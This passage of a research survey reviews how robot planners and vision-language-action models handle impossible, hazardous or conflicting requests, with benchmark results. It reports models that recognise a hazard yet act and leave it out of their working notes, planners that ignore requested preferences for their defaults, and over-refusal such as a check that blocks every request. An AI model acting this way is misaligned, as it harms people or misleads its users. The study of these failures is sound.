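The joint score for single agents is based on real runs of both impossible and solvable tasks, and GPT-5.5 has the highest average, 61.2%. On the hardest of the four benchmarks, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, it scored 37.1%, the best of the nine models. That benchmark has 107 impossible tasks and 165 solvable ones, so an agent that always stopped would have scored 39.3%.

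Cheng and colleagues also report that agents often gave correct answers without the missing tools, perhaps because they had memorised the public benchmarks. For every model, the reported number of these correct answers equals the number of all wrong continuations, so it isn't clear how many answers were right.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

All the models in Yeke and colleagues' study date from before mid-2026. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on household hazards, where the robot can carry out the instruction but shouldn't, for example because a cat is in the path of the microwave door it has to close. They gave each model 91 simulated scenes, with three differently worded instructions for each scene. The model only had to judge whether carrying out the instruction would be risky in one test, and controlled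 a robot arm in the other.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

The strongest models refused much more often than the planners in RoboAbstention did with their original prompt, though the two tests are about different things. The gap between the first two columns is more relevant to checking preferences. GPT-6 Luna recognised almost every hazard when asked about it but then usually went ahead. In about half of the harmful episodes across all twelve models tested, the model did not mention the hazard or the victim in the notes it wrote as it worked.

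There is good reason to make the check for fit a separate question that the robot must answer before it plans. Asking the models to write brief reasoning before each action didn't reduce harm, which was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without it. A more specific reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%.

Models may also raise false alarms when asked the separate question. Chang and colleagues used 12 safe scenes to check for unnecessary refusals when the models controlled the arm. But they asked for risk judgements only about the hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% in the first column.

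### Ignoring a preference that the robot could satisfy

Planners also make the opposite error of failing to follow a preference that fits the environment. *ROBOTVALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) studies household situations in which a robot has several reasonable options that serve different values. In one, an older woman is struggling on her way to the bathroom while her husband is out in the yard. The robot could offer help, stay nearby to respect her privacy and independence, or call her husband to reduce the risk of a fall.

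The first version of the benchmark, from June 2026, has 10,073 such scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios, the possible actions, and the reactions of the people affected. Those reactions determined the value each action served. An image generator then produced a picture of the scene from the robot's viewpoint.

The researchers first let each model choose freely. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. Every scenario contained an action that served the requested value, so the preference always fitted the environment.

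In a revised version from September 2026, ten models chose a correct action 65.3% to 79.7% of the time when the requested value matched their default choice. When it conflicted with the default, they chose correctly 13.4% to 24.6% of the time. Choosing at random would have been correct about 20% of the time.

The comparison with chance somewhat understates the instruction's effect. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its default choice would score zero in the conflicting cases, so the instruction did change some decisions. But it usually failed to change them, and misunderstanding explains only part of the problem. Even when a model could correctly identify the value an action served, its accuracy in the conflicting cases was only 15.9% to 29.3%.

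Someone who asks such a robot to put privacy first may therefore still find it waiting outside the bathroom door. An observer might conclude that the preference was impossible to satisfy in that home, when the planner had reverted to its default.

Most of the models tested were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the larger models that came out later in 2026. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on part of the benchmark, which raised its accuracy in the conflicting cases from 17.96% to 77.80%. The training and test scenarios came from the same generator, but accuracy also rose from 47.98% to 53.50% on a separate, text-only test of following a requested value.

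## How policies that turn instructions into motion respond to impossible requests

The planners in the last section write something that a person or a program can read before the robot moves. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, usually a short batch at a time, without a written plan that someone could check for a missing object. A model that outputs only motion also can't reply that a request makes no sense, so the closest it can come to refusing is to keep still.

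Training does little to teach a VLA model to stay still when an instruction is impossible. Most of these models learn by imitating recordings of successful tasks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each recording starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and that some developers also delete the moments when the robot isn't moving. The model therefore never sees an example in which the right response is to do nothing. Even the planners that Yeke and colleagues tested, which could have refused in words, usually went ahead.

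### Reaching for an object that isn't there

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many VLA models complete over 90% of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores largely reflect memorisation, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In one task, the robot must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before.

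Later measurements suggest that a model can process an instruction without following it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a different object that was visible and within reach. In 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, the arm went for the object from the original task. Yet simple classifiers could identify the object named in the new instruction from the models' internal activations. A random sentence also lowered the success of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, from 98.2% to 64.9% on the original tasks, so the wording had some effect.

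The wording matters less when the scene alone identifies the task, as it does in the salad dressing group, where each scene goes with one task. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar problem in another benchmark, where a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In a different group of LIBERO tasks, ten tasks share one kitchen, so the robot needs the instruction to determine which one to do. Giving π0.5 a random sentence as its instruction cut its success on these tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%.

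Despite that drop, the robot kept acting. Jang and colleagues ran six models in the same kitchen and checked whether the robot completed any of the ten tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed the designated task in 9% of trials but completed at least one of the ten tasks in 94%. All six models started moving in every trial. The researchers counted a robot as not starting only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed nothing.

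They also gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both versions moved every time, and they completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 61% and 73% of trials. When the instruction named a different but possible task, they did that task in 92% and 96% of trials. In this kitchen, the instruction determined which task the robot did, but an impossible instruction didn't prevent it from doing one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that altered instructions can trigger other behaviours from training, even when those behaviours don't satisfy the request.

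### Comparing possible and impossible versions of a task

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a bowl in a drawer that doesn't exist, and the bowl ends up on the table. The robot may have held back, or it may have picked up the bowl and dropped it. Both count as failures in an ordinary test. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) is designed to distinguish holding back from continued pursuit that ends in failure, which the paper calls "Failed Persistence".

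The researchers took 40 LIBERO tasks and rewrote the instructions to make them impossible, leaving the scenes unchanged. Some of the new instructions contradict themselves, and others mention an absent object, rely on a false spatial relation or require something physically impossible. The researchers checked every case by hand and kept 1,413.

Each model attempts a task with the original instruction and with the impossible one, from the same starting state. The first run shows whether the robot can do the task at all. To study refusal, the researchers use only pairs in which the original run succeeds and the robot doesn't complete the original task in the impossible run. They compare the two runs in three ways:

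1. **Target approach** is how much closer the gripper gets to the object, as a share of the original run. If it gets 30 cm closer in the original run and 27 cm closer in the impossible one, the score is 90%.
2. **Trajectory similarity** is $e^{-D/0.1}$, where $D$ is the average distance in metres between matching points on the two paths. Paths 2 cm apart score 82%, and paths 10 cm apart score 37%.
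3. **Action suppression** is the reduction in the strength of the robot's movements. A robot that doesn't move scores 100%.

Hou and colleagues would count a failure as observable evidence of refusal only if the robot could do the original task and these measures together showed that it had stopped pursuing it. These are their results for eight models, with the last two columns covering only the failures in the selected pairs:

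| Model | Success with the original instruction | Did the original task despite the impossible instruction | Target approach in failures | Action suppression in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 13.3% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |
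| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 32.0% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 20.1% |

Success rates alone can overstate how careful a model is. OpenVLA looks the most careful by that measure because its rate fell by 56 points, but when it failed, its gripper still made about 69% of the usual approach on average. For every model, at least a quarter of the failures had a target approach of about 90% or more. In other failures, the robot departed much further from its usual behaviour, so Hou and colleagues don't class every failure as persistence.

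They also report that the first 20 actions in these failures closely resembled the original run, with average similarities of 65% to 85%. This is weaker evidence, because both runs start from the same position. If the arm normally moves steadily to a point 5 cm away over those 20 actions, an arm that never moved would still score about 78%. Target approach avoids this problem because a motionless arm scores zero. It can still mislead in tasks with several steps, where the robot may be approaching an object for a step that is possible.

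Self-contradictory instructions changed the outcome least. The models still did the original task in an average of 69.9% of those runs, compared with 64.3% when an object was absent and about 47% when the request was physically impossible, which is the case closest to an incompatible preference. The result for contradictions is surprising because they are the only one of these problems that a model could detect from the words alone.

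Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help, although a similar prompt had made text-writing planners abstain far more often. With this prompt, π0-FAST did the original task 20.8 points less often when the request was impossible, but its success on ordinary requests fell by 38.8 points. Jang and colleagues tried adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move", which stopped none of their six models and reduced one model's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. They conclude that the models treated the sentence as part of the task description.

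### Training a model to reject instructions

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, gave a robot an explicit way to reject instructions. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, takes the scene and the instruction as input and generates a short reply containing one of two special tokens. If the token is for acting, the system passes the token's internal representation to a policy called 3D Diffuser Actor, which turns it into movements. If the token is for rejecting, the policy receives a set of zeros that stops the arm. The researchers first train only the language model, then train it together with the policy, so that the representation can carry details the policy wouldn't have extracted from text.

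They used CALVIN, a simulated desk where a robot arm can do 34 tasks, and created 14,412 defective instructions of six kinds:

- colours or textures that nothing in the scene has
- shapes or sizes that nothing in the scene has
- absent objects
- movements the arm can't make
- unsafe requests
- irrelevant or nonsensical requests

For the first four kinds, a program swapped words in existing instructions, changing "go push the blue block" to "go push the orange block", for example. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe and irrelevant instructions. About half of the instructions combine several changes. The researchers kept 159 instructions for testing and mixed the rest with ordinary CALVIN data in a ratio of three to seven.

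In each test, the robot receives a defective instruction and then five feasible tasks in a row. The score is the average number of the five it completes. Rejecting the defective instruction earns no points, so the score measures how much that instruction harms performance on the later tasks, not how often the robot rejects it.

| System | Familiar wording | New wording | New wording after a defective instruction |
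|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Diffuser Actor alone | 3.35 | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o check, then 3D Diffuser Actor | 3.35 | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 3.53 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

Learning to reject instructions didn't reduce RationalVLA's performance on ordinary tasks. It had the best score in every column, but most of its lead over the system with the GPT-4o check came from handling new wording better. The defective instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by 9% and the other system's by 8%, so these results don't show that a rejection token works better than a separate check. RationalVLA was also trained on over 14,000 defective instructions, while GPT-4o was trained on none.

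The real-robot tests have the same limitation. RationalVLA succeeded in 80% of trials that included a defective instruction, compared with 8.3% for the system with the GPT-4o check. In trials without a defective instruction, the rates were 85% and 16.7%. Some instructions in these tests were worded very oddly, such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon.

RationalVLA did worst after requests for movements that the arm couldn't make. These requests are closer to an incompatible preference than requests for a block of the wrong colour are. The model may also have learned which words to reject instead of comparing them with the scene. The desks in CALVIN differ in their textures and in where the objects are. If none of them has an orange block, the model can safely reject "orange" without checking the scene.

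### Explanations, corrections and their cost

If a robot simply stops when it gets an impossible request, the person has to guess why. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA model trained to explain the problem in words and suggest something it can do. The method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), uses pairs of true and false instructions for nine simulated tasks. Some false instructions are plausible, such as "open the middle block" in a scene with drawers, and others are absurd, such as "open the top elephant". The IVA project page reports that the model detected 100% of the plausible ones and 97.78% of the absurd ones. On ordinary tasks, it succeeded 42.67% of the time, compared with 38.67% for the baseline model. Both success rates have an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points, so the training did not clearly reduce performance, but a small drop could have gone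 unnoticed.

*Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the details of the training matter a great deal. The researchers created impossible examples with little effort by attaching instructions from other LIBERO scenes to kitchen scenes that lacked at least one of the named objects. The correct response was to stay still. Training on these examples reduced unwanted movement, but the robot was still moving in about 41% of video frames.

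The researchers then trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction matched it. The first version blocked every request, including the possible ones. It had learned to recognise the kitchen, because all the impossible training examples came from kitchen scenes and all the possible ones came from elsewhere. Giving the written judgement too much weight in training also cut success on possible tasks from 20 out of 20 to 6 out of 20, even when the judgement didn't block anything.

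With possible instructions for the same kitchen added and the weight reduced, the check blocked 166 of 180 mismatched requests and passed all 20 possible ones. The arm stayed still even in the 14 cases the check missed. But passing 20 out of 20 is still consistent with wrongly blocking up to about 14% of possible requests, and those errors could outweigh the check's benefit if impossible requests are rare.

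Jang and colleagues trained GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or random. It then completed no tasks when given such instructions, and it still completed 91.5% to 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 92.5% without this training. But when an instruction named an absent object, the robot moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. It had learned to recognize meaningless instructions, but a request for a missing object resembles an ordinary one.

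### Checking inside the policy or before it

A separate vision-language model can check a request before the policy acts on it, as in the system with GPT-4o. Developers can replace or improve this model without retraining the policy, and it can explain its decision. It can also assess feasibility as a separate task, which in the hazard tests described earlier revealed problems that models ignored while controlling the arm.

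A check outside the policy tests the instruction but not the movement that follows. If someone asks for the soup and there is soup on the table, the check should approve the request. The policy may still pick up the salad dressing, just as the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests usually picked up the original object. Moving the check inside the policy doesn't automatically solve this problem, but training both parts together, as in RationalVLA, at least bases the judgement and the movement on the same representation of the goal.

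A check can also use the policy's internal activations without changing the policy. In *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026), the system compares the current image and instruction with those from successful runs. If they are similar, the robot acts. If they are somewhat different, the vision-language part of the model adds details about the scene to the instruction, and the system checks once more. If they are very different, the robot abstains. The system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 87.5%.

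Because this method measures how unfamiliar a situation is, it could reject an unusual preference that the robot could satisfy. It might also approve a familiar request that doesn't fit, since a shelf with eight boxes looks much like a shelf with six. LIBERO-CF, a benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), could be used to test for the first mistake. Its 50 tasks are possible in familiar scenes but were rare or absent in training, so a good check should approve them all.

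Jang and colleagues argue that the eventual goal should be a model that decides for itself whether to start acting, with the robot's actions following from that decision. For the models they tested, however, they conclude that any guarantee has to come from outside the policy.

A robot could use both kinds of check, but the false alarms add up. Suppose each check catches 90% of impossible requests and wrongly rejects 5% of possible ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 99% but wrongly reject almost 10%. With the scoring used for the household tests and an 80% success rate on possible requests, adding the second check improves the overall score only if

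$$r\,(0.99 - 0.90) > (1-r)\,(0.0975 - 0.05) \times 0.8$$

where $r$ is the share of requests that are impossible. That requires $r$ to be above about 30%. A second check makes more sense when acting on an impossible request could break something, because a missed conflict then costs more than an unnecessary refusal.

For the eight boxes, a check before the policy is more practical because it can pass the measurements to a program that adds up the widths. A check inside the policy would have to learn to detect the problem from examples of shelves that are too short, but the training sets described here consist mainly of missing objects, wrong descriptions and actions the robot can't perform.

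## Conflicts that come to light only after the robot has started

A check made before the robot moves can use only the information the robot has at that moment. The owner's second shelf may be in a room the robot hasn't entered, the owner may have wishes nobody has mentioned yet, or someone may be standing in front of the shelf when the robot arrives.

### Searching before reporting that something is missing

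The robot can confirm that a second shelf exists by seeing it once, but ruling one out takes more than a single look. Before it tells the owner that there is nowhere to put eight boxes unstacked, it has to check the places where other storage might be.

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of search with objects that are missing from a room. An agent follows a written instruction through a scanned building, seeing only what is visible from where it stands. It must either find the object or report that it isn't in the room. In a memory study the paper cites, people misremembered where an item was about one time in seven, so these mistakes are common.

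That figure gives an idea of how thorough a search has to be. Suppose the owner says there is a plate in the kitchen and is right six times in seven. If the plate could equally well be anywhere in the kitchen, and the robot always recognises it when it comes into view, then after seeing a share $c$ of the kitchen without finding the plate, the probability that it is absent is

$$\frac{1/7}{1/7 + (6/7)(1-c)} = \frac{1}{1+6(1-c)}$$

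After seeing 70% of the kitchen without finding the plate, the robot should still treat the plate as probably there, because the probability that it is absent is only 36%. The robot would have to see about 98% of the kitchen without finding the plate to be 90% sure that it is absent.

Su and colleagues started with feasible instructions from an existing dataset. A language model replaced each target with a plausible object that wasn't in the room, and an object detector checked every view of the room to confirm that the object was absent. For example, an instruction to turn off the exhaust fan in a laundry room became one to sit on the stool. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in under 2%. The main test has 1,436 instructions in ten buildings that the agents hadn't trained on. Half are feasible, so an agent that always answered "not found" would be right at most half the time.

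Simply adding a "not found" action to a navigation model tends to make it stop searching too early. These models usually learn by imitating example routes. Unlike a route to a visible object, a search has no obvious end. It can reasonably take many routes, and the examples don't mark when the agent has looked enough. Small departures from the examples also add up, until the model has to decide whether to stop in situations it never trained on. DUET, a navigation model extended this way, saw only 69.5% of the objects in the room on average.

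Their own method, ROAM, separates reaching the room from searching it:

1. A navigator based on DUET takes the agent to the room. It needs training only in how to reach rooms, so nobody has to record example searches.
2. A language model then chooses where to go next, using descriptions of each view. Another program estimates how far the agent could move in each direction before hitting an obstacle, which steers the search towards large unexplored areas.
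3. The agent reports success if an object detector is confident enough that it sees the target. It can report "not found" only when it has enough evidence, has nowhere new to look or has used up its search budget.

The main score, REV-SPL, is zero unless the agent reaches the right room and gives the right answer. Otherwise it is

$$C \times \min\left(\frac{p}{\ell}, \frac{\ell}{p}\right)$$

where $C$ is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, $p$ is how far it travelled inside the room, and $\ell$ is the length of a reference search. An agent that sees 80% of the objects but travels only half the reference distance scores 40%.

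| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with "not found" | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 22.0% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

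ROAM has the best scores, but most of its lead over DUET in correct answers comes from reaching the room more often. Once in the room, DUET answered correctly about 63% of the time and ROAM with GPT-3.5 about 64%. Guessing would be right about half the time. ROAM searched more thoroughly but was not much better at telling whether the object was there.

The score is also odd for feasible instructions. An agent that spots a cup from the doorway and stops is quick and correct, but it scores zero because it hasn't travelled inside the room. Requiring travel inside the room discourages agents from reporting that an object is absent without evidence, but it makes little sense when the object is in plain sight.

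The language models in these tests are old. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents with no training for the task now rival industrial-scale navigation systems, so current models would probably reach the room far more often. They would still need to search it properly. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) instructs its agents to distinguish a room they have walked through from one whose surfaces they have inspected. *CLOSER* (2026) adds that a yes-or-no check forces a decision even when the view supports neither answer. It also reports that a model's confidence is a poor guide, because models often make confident predictions about distant or partly hidden objects. A robot that sees the edge of what might be a shelf should therefore be able to answer "can't tell yet" and move closer.

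### Constraints that emerge as the plan changes

People often mention a preference only when a plan goes against it, so a robot could search the whole house and still not know what the owner wants. *AdaPlanBench* simulates this with 307 household tasks, for which language models write plans as text but don't control a robot. Each task has hidden world constraints, which are missing or broken tools, and hidden user constraints, which are preferences about how to do the job. In one task, the model has to plan how to open a tight jar of pickles. The house has no usable butter knife, large bowl or rubber mallet, and the user doesn't want to strike the jar against anything or hold it under a running tap.

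At first, the agent sees only the task. It proposes a plan, language-model judges compare the plan with the hidden constraints, and a simulated user reveals the ones the plan broke. The agent then revises the plan. If a plan requires missing tools and also goes against the user's preferences, the user mentions only the missing tools. The researchers put these first because a missing tool makes the plan impossible, whereas a person might compromise on a preference. But this order can waste a turn. Suppose the agent suggests tapping the lid with a mallet and learns that there isn't one. It may then suggest tapping with a wooden spoon, only to learn that the user doesn't want any tapping.

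The exchange ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when two turns in a row reveal nothing new, or after 20 turns. To succeed, the final plan must satisfy every constraint and score at least 4 out of 5 on each measure of quality, such as whether it would work.

The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, with about 10, 20 and 40 constraints of each kind per task. Success fell steadily as the number of constraints rose. At the middle level, GPT-5 scored highest of the ten models, at 67.75%, followed by GPT-5 Mini at 61.89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.53%, and the three Qwen3 models scored below 20%. These models are no longer the strongest, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

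The researchers kept a known solution for each task and removed constraints that would rule it out. They also removed contradictory sets of preferences, such as disliking both quiet and noisy places. Each task should therefore have a solution consistent with the preferences at every level, and an agent that declared the preferences impossible would be wrong, as in the household tests. However, when people checked the filter's decisions on 30 tasks, they found 2.31% false negatives and 3.72% false positives. The hardest tasks have about 80 constraints each, so a few of those tasks may be impossible.

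Many failed plans satisfied all the constraints but didn't complete the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan broke no constraints in 91.21% of tasks, far above its success rate. In one case, it proposed smoothing a wrinkled shirt by laying a mattress on it for an hour. GPT-5, asked to fix a lamp with damaged wiring, labelled the lamp unsafe and put it in a box. In the earlier notation, these plans are in $S$ but not in $T$. When constraints arrive one at a time, an agent can keep giving up parts of the task until its plan satisfies only the preferences.

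Forgetting explains only a small part of the problem. When the researchers added a list of all the revealed constraints to every turn, models typically satisfied the constraints 5 to 15 percentage points more often, but for three of four models the success rate rose by less than 3 points. Feedback on plan quality raised success by about 10 points but led models to break constraints they had previously satisfied.

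User constraints alone hurt performance more than world constraints alone. A missing iron rules out one tool, but a preference against high heat rules out the iron, a hair dryer and a steamer. A robot could therefore learn more by asking early about broad preferences than by listing every object in the house. Asking early matters more for a robot than for a model writing text, because a text plan can be rejected before anyone acts on it. GPT-5 averaged 6.2 turns per task, and a robot that discovered each conflict by trying the plan could have made about five failed attempts over that many turns.

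### Someone else is using the sink

Other people can also make a plan fail after it has passed every check. In the main example in *COMMET*, a robot has to put an apple in the sink, but someone is washing their hands there. The robot could wait, go to another sink, ask its user for help or ask the person to move. The best choice depends on the user, who may be in a hurry or may not want to disturb anyone.

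The system recognises four types of conflict:

- **Goal absence:** the object or place the robot needs is missing.
- **Human interaction:** another person talks to the robot or gives it a different order.
- **Human occupancy:** someone is using the space or object the robot needs.
- **Object state:** a door is closed, a container is full, or something else about an object prevents the next step.

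The last type is often the hardest to see. *ADAPT* describes a benchmark for it, in which what an agent can do with an object changes over time and the instruction doesn't mention the change.

*COMMET* looks for conflicts in two stages. The first compares the situation with stored examples, using cosine similarity, a measure that is close to 1 when two texts or images are very alike. If speech near the robot closely matches a stored example of someone interrupting, the robot reports a human interaction conflict straight away. Otherwise it compares the task, the current step and the camera image:

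$$\text{score} = 0.87 \times \text{text similarity} + 0.13 \times \text{image similarity}$$

If the best score reaches a threshold, the robot uses the label of the matching example. Otherwise, it passes the case to a slower vision-language model that the researchers trained on their own examples. The threshold is 0.93 for the larger of two versions. A text similarity of 0.95 and an image similarity of 0.80 give a score just over 0.93, so the robot uses the stored example's label. If the image similarity is 0.70 instead, the robot calls the model.

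The image has only a small weight in the score, so if the task and step are identical to a stored example, the score reaches 0.93 whenever the image similarity is above about 0.46. A robot doing a familiar task might therefore skip the second stage even though the sink looks quite different from before.

| Detector | Accuracy with no conflict | Accuracy with a conflict | Overall accuracy | Seconds per check |
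|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.67% | 50.00% | 73.58% | 5.01 |
| Stored examples only | 90.00% | 55.43% | 75.00% | 0.06 |
| Larger trained model only | 95.00% | 77.17% | 87.26% | 2.01 |
| *COMMET*, smaller version | 98.33% | 66.30% | 84.43% | 1.34 |
| *COMMET*, larger version | 95.00% | 77.17% | 87.26% | 1.81 |

The larger version has the same accuracy as its trained model alone and is a fifth of a second faster. These times imply that the slower model still handled nearly nine in ten checks. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the thresholds, so the researchers may have chosen them on the test examples, which would inflate the results.

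The time a check takes matters because *COMMET* counts a conflict only when the person or object is within about a metre. Someone farther away may have moved by the time the robot arrives, so an earlier warning could be a false alarm. But a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 0.9 metres during a 1.81-second check, which leaves almost no room to stop. During a check with GPT-4o, it would travel 2.5 metres.

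After detecting a conflict, the robot uses the user's past choices to predict what they would want. Users look at 20 example conflicts, five of each type, pick a solution for each and rate its urgency on three levels. GPT-4o then summarises the five choices for the relevant type and selects a solution for the new case. The researchers built an interface for users to rate these predictions but do not report how accurate they were.

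*COMMET* also assumes that every solution on its list is feasible. A user who chose "find another sink" in the examples may have pictured a house with two sinks. In a house with only one, the predicted preference doesn't fit, and the robot would go looking for a second sink that doesn't exist. The robot should remove impossible options first, then predict the user's choice from the rest.

Situations with several people are still difficult for newer models. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as the controllers of a simulated household robot. All the frontier models did worst in the episodes about managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. Refusing a request may also not be enough once the robot is in the middle of a situation. In another episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for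 juice and asks for it. If the robot only refuses, the cup stays within the child's reach, so to pass, the robot must also move the cup.

### Checking longer or acting sooner

More checking would catch some of these conflicts, but it takes time. Suppose a trip to measure the shelf costs the robot one minute, and a failed attempt to put the boxes in a row costs five. If $p$ is the chance of failure without measuring, acting immediately wastes $5p$ minutes on average. If measuring always prevents the failure, it costs one minute whatever happens. The robot should measure when

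$$5p > 1,$$

that is, when the chance of failure exceeds one in five. *The Last Expectation* (2026) gives the general form of this calculation, in which the expected cost of an action is its own cost plus the cost of failure times the probability of failure.

Real checks miss some problems, and if measuring prevents only a share $d$ of failures, the threshold rises to $1/(5d)$. A check that caught 77% of problems, as *COMMET*'s larger version did with conflicts, would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were above 26%. The threshold falls when failures take longer to clear up. If the boxes hold glass and a failed attempt would take an hour to clear up, a perfect one-minute check is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 60.

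A second check is usually worth less than the first. Suppose the chance of failure is 50%, and the first check catches 80% of problems and raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of failure drops to about 17%, which is below one in five, so even a perfect second check would take more time than it saved. Su and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. ROAM travelled more than twice as far inside the room with GPT-4o as with GPT-3.5, but saw less than one percentage point more of the objects.

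A robot can't detect some problems just by looking. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated thousands of failed attempts by a robot arm and trained classifiers to identify the causes. When the robot couldn't find an object, a single image taken before the attempt was enough to identify the cause 91% of the time, for example that the object was absent or hidden. When an object slipped from the gripper, the same kind of image was no better than chance, but data from the robot's force sensors identified the cause 99% of the time. The contrast is partly due to the simulator, whose images didn't show weight or friction. Still, the robot with the boxes can measure their width by looking, but it has to lift a box to tell whether it is too heavy.

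The robot can also check by asking a person. Pathak and Krishna set a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, 3 for a question and 10 for a wrong repair, plus 1 for the correct repair that must follow a wrong one. Their simulated person answered correctly 80% of the time, gave no useful answer 15% of the time and was wrong 5% of the time. With these numbers, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1, and the robot should never ask if the penalty is 10.

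In Pathak and Krishna's tests of six open vision-language models, the cost of a question hardly affected how often the models asked one. Moving the answer "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning reduced how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 6% or less in three of the six combinations of model and failure type they examined closely. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on stated costs and the robot's demonstrated accuracy rather than on how confident the model sounds.

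The robot can also check with less effort. *ESearch-R1* (2025) treats movement as something to limit and has the agent consult its memory when that could settle the question. A robot that measured a shelf last week doesn't need another trip unless someone has moved the shelf. Checking can be dangerous as well as slow, and *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) considers robots that may be destroyed before they collect the information they went for. The equivalent at home might be a robot knocking over glasses as it reaches past them to measure the back of a shelf.
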